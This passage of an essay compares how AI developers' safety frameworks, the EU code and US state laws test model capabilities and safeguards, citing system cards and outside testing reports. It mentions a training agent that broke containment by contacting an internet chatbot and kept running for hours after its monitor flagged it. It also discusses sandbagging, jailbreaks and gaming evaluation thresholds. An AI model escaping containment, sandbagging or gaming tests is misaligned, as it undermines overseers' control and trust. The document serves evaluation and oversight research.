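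The Japanese news summary *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026) reports that OpenAI's researchers sometimes run a model on a far larger scale than the public would, and once used 10,000 agents on a famous problem in fluid mathematics. An evaluation designed around an attacker with a few thousand dollars could therefore underestimate what the model can do inside the company.

The other detail is the timing of a containment failure in September, when an agent in training sent questions to a chatbot on the internet. The monitor caught this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but the work continued for about two and a half hours. This would count as a success in a detection rate, so a useful test of a safeguard also has to measure the delay before anybody stops the model. OpenAI now aims to cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds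 of an order to do so.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* goes further and calls for structured safety documents before any frontier reinforcement-learning run continues. Ideally, these would become safety cases, the evidence-based arguments about risk that other safety-critical industries use. OpenAI describes this as an aspiration. If OpenAI achieves it, evaluators will have to explain how the elicited scores and the safeguard tests support the same conclusion.

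### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave Anthropic the best overall grade of any developer, partly for its comparatively established safety framework. OpenAI came first for risk assessment because it ran a broader set of evaluations and worked with a range of outside testers.

The 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* has elicitation rules much like OpenAI's. Testers should assume that jailbreaks and model theft are possible, so they test a model without its safety training and allow for the scaffolds, fine-tuning and expert prompting that a realistic attacker could use. They also forecast whether better elicitation will raise the results before the next round of tests. For safeguards, red teamers have to show that attackers with realistic resources are very unlikely to get dangerous help *consistently*.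 A single successful jailbreak doesn't breach that standard, but how many would is a matter of judgment. The third version, from February 2026, relies more on regular risk reports, in which Anthropic makes its case for how high the overall risk is.

The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* handles the margin differently, by having evaluators set an alert threshold below each critical level of ability. The aim is to leave a gap wide enough that a model won't cross it before the next tests. The size of the gap depends on how fast models improve, including through better scaffolds. The framework asks evaluators to equip models with scaffolds like those that others will probably build. It also asks for tests of how well safeguards withstand the threat. Neither company's policy sets a minimum score for consistency or for coping with reworded requests.

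### The EU's code

The safety and security chapter of the EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) is more specific about elicitation than any of the American laws. Developers can sign the code to show that they comply with the AI Act. Those that do agree to use state-of-the-art elicitation, for example by adjusting computing budgets, scaffolds and tools, and to guard against both weak elicitation and sandbagging. Their elicitation has to match both what relevant attackers could realistically manage and how people are expected to use the model, so it covers ordinary conditions as well as the best ones.

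The code also covers failures. Signatories test whether their safeguards work as planned, whether anyone can get around them, and whether they are likely to weaken over time. Their safety margins have to allow for both weak elicitation and broken safeguards. The code lists unreliable performance among the model traits that can contribute to a systemic risk, but it doesn't require a general reliability score, and a chatbot that often miscalculates refunds would probably fall outside the code.

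Signatories can use different protocols, but they must describe theirs to the EU's AI Office. Their reports explain how they elicited and scored the model, and include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. Five samples are too few to estimate a failure rate, but they can expose a misleading prompt or a faulty grader, which readers can't detect from a percentage.

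### Three state laws

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework that explains how they assess catastrophic risks and decide whether a model has crossed a threshold. When they release a new frontier model, they must also summarise the assessment results and say how far outsiders were involved. The law doesn't specify a scaffold, token budget or number of attempts, so a developer could comply with a weak test if it described the test honestly.

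New York's RAISE Act, as amended, largely follows California's approach and takes effect in January 2027. The version the legislature passed in 2025 would have required developers to keep records detailed enough for others to repeat their tests. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026) reports that developers will have 72 hours to report critical safety incidents, compared with 15 days in California. These reports are the main evidence of failure that the laws require, and developers file them only after something has gone wrong.

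Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect in January 2027. Morrison Foerster, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028. An auditor can check whether a company ran the tests it promised, but that check alone wouldn't improve a weak test, such as ten attempts on one easy prompt.

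| Document | Best-case ability | Attacks on safeguards | Ordinary reliability | Protocol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's two frameworks | Required | Required, with a target for each safeguard | One possible argument for safety | Rules on settings and refusals, no number of attempts |
| Anthropic's policy (2025) | Required | Required | No minimum | Rules on access and resources, no number of attempts |
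| Google DeepMind's framework (2025) | Required | Required | No minimum | Mostly open |
| EU code | Required | Required | A possible source of systemic risk | Open, but developers must describe it |
| SB 53, RAISE Act and SB 315 | Developer chooses the method | Developer chooses the method | No minimum | Open |

### How two system cards report the results

Developers publish the results in a system card, a report on a model's tests and safeguards. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) separates the two pictures, covering jailbreaks and hidden instructions in chapter 5 and dangerous abilities in chapter 10. Other chapters cover everyday failures, with one on hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact) and a test elsewhere of what the model tells users when its search tool is broken.

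In its summary of the card, OpenAI says that Astra responded more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol to difficult requests taken from real use and from human red teaming. This result helps compare the two models, but it doesn't measure how likely a persistent attacker is to succeed, because such an attacker would write new requests for Astra instead of reusing ones that had worked elsewhere. OpenAI says it also looked for new attacks, using intensive automated red teaming on GPT-5.6 to find "universal" jailbreaks, which are single methods that work on many different requests.

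OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (November 2026) covers abilities and safeguards under one heading, the Preparedness Assessment. The headline ratings still describe ability alone, so a better safeguard wouldn't lower them. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reports that both GPT-6.2 models are rated Critical for cybersecurity and High for biology and chemistry, while only Astra is rated High for self-improvement. The decision to release the models draws on both kinds of evidence, because it rests on a judgement that the safeguards are good enough for models with those ratings.

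An outside test of the same release combined the two kinds of testing more closely. *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (SecureBio, 2026) describes tests of several variants of the same underlying model. One had no biological safeguards. Another lacked only the system-level classifiers, which are separate programs that check for dangerous biology, so any refusals had to come from the model itself. The rest had the full set of safeguards that customers would get.

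The full versions refused every request for help with evading screening. An early version without the classifiers rarely refused, unlike earlier models tested in the same way. SecureBio reported this to OpenAI, which supplied an updated version that refused every request on that task. The model's biological ability had changed little overall.

Testing only the finished product or only the model's abilities would have missed the problem. A missing layer matters even when another still works. Suppose two independent layers each stop 95% of dangerous requests, so that one request in 400 gets past both. If the first layer stops working, one in 20 gets through, which is 20 times as many. Real layers may fail on the same requests, so the gain from having two is probably smaller, and testers can measure it only by switching layers off.

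SecureBio got access on 26 October, sent its first findings on 30 October, received the updated versions on 6 November and delivered its final report on 13 November. OpenAI released the model on 17 November. That was enough time to find and repair one weakness, but the testers had only a week with the repaired version.

### What both groups could report

AISI now tests frontier models at several token budgets and reports reach and reliability at each one, so that readers can tell a weak model from a test that stopped too early. It is also trying to define a "minimum informative budget" by checking when extra compute stops increasing the number of tasks a model can solve. Suppose a model's reach is 40 tasks out of 100 with 5 million tokens, 52 with 10 million, 58 with 20 million and still 58 with 40 million. The minimum informative budget for the scaffold used would be about 20 million tokens,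 and anyone who tested at 5 million should report the result as incomplete. Red teamers could use the same budget to rule out the token limit as the reason a model fails on reworded tasks.

Rabanser and colleagues propose publishing a reliability profile next to accuracy, with separate results for consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. An organisation could then set minimum scores an agent must reach before it moves from an isolated trial to real work. A customer-service agent might need high consistency and predictability, and a coding agent might face stricter limits on destructive commands. The requirements would rise as people review less of the agent's work. The organisation would also have to repeat the tests, because databases and tools change after the first approval.

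Such minimums have to include accuracy. Agents that fail consistently also score high on the consistency formula, so the most and least accurate agents in the Princeton study would both have passed a consistency threshold of 0.8 on GAIA. A threshold on the average of all the scores would have a similar flaw, because a very good score on tool faults could offset a poor one on reworded requests.

Neither proposal is much use unless readers know how the testers got their numbers. The next table shows how an evaluator could state the protocol for two invented results.

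| What to state | Elicitation result | Safeguard result |
|---|---|---|
| Finding | Solved 34 of 100 tasks at least once | Gave dangerous help on 6 of 100 requests |
| Attempts | Five per task | Up to 200 per request |
| Inputs tried | 12 prompts on practice tasks, then the best one on the test | 40 attack methods, with every result counted |
| Budget | 50 million tokens per run | Three experts for two weeks |
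| Feedback | None | Attackers saw each reply and adapted |
| Rule for success | Final answer passed hidden tests | A specialist judged the help usable |
| Discarded runs | Four, because the server failed | None |

The row for inputs tried does the most to prevent misleading claims, because a striking failure or success means much less if testers picked it from 5,000 results. Counts from both groups also let readers see whether two reports conflict or the testers just stopped searching at different points.

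### Cost, gaming and sensitive detail

Large budgets and repeated runs are expensive. At the $10 per run that AISI and Irregular reported for long cyber tasks, five attempts at each of 100 tasks would cost $5,000, and ten times the budget per run could bring that close to $50,000. Evaluators can avoid much of this cost by using the larger budget only on tasks the model hasn't yet solved, where it could reveal new capabilities. They would still need some long runs on the solved tasks to measure reliability. AISI is working on ways to forecast high-budget performance from cheaper runs.

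These sums are small for a large developer. Constantin reports that OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20% in computing overhead, which must cost far more than any of these tests. Universities and small companies have more reason to object to the cost, but they could run fewer tasks and report a wider margin of error. Stating the protocol takes them almost no extra work, because most of it is already in their logs.

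Gaming is harder to prevent. Rabanser and colleagues warn that developers could train for good reliability scores without fixing the underlying faults, and that companies could use a good score to justify releasing an agent too early. They want reliability to be one condition for deployment, alongside human oversight and monitoring.

A company can also easily pass a threshold on a small test by retesting. Suppose it requires an agent to succeed on at least 95% of 20 tasks. An agent with a true success rate of 90% has a 39% chance of passing. If the company makes a trivial change after each failure and retests the agent on 20 new tasks, the chance of passing at least once in three tests is 77%. With 300 different tasks, the agent's chance of passing a single test drops well below 1%. Keeping the tasks private would stop the company from training on the answers, and requiring it to report every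 test, including tests of versions it later dropped, would show how often it had tried.

The last objection is that a detailed report can help attackers. They can copy a published jailbreak, and a criminal could even use a capability curve to work out how much to spend. SB 53 lets developers redact their reports if they explain the reason, and OpenAI reserves the right to redact or summarise results to protect safety or its intellectual property. The intellectual property reason needs watching because it could cover almost any embarrassing detail about a test.

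Outside assessors can see material that the public can't. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes a pilot in which METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire work in a secure environment on the company's premises, under rules on conflicts of interest, disputes and delays before publication. Under such an arrangement, a developer could report in a public card that red teamers made 5,000 attempts and succeeded 12 times, without publishing the successful prompts. The assessors could read those prompts and confirm the count.
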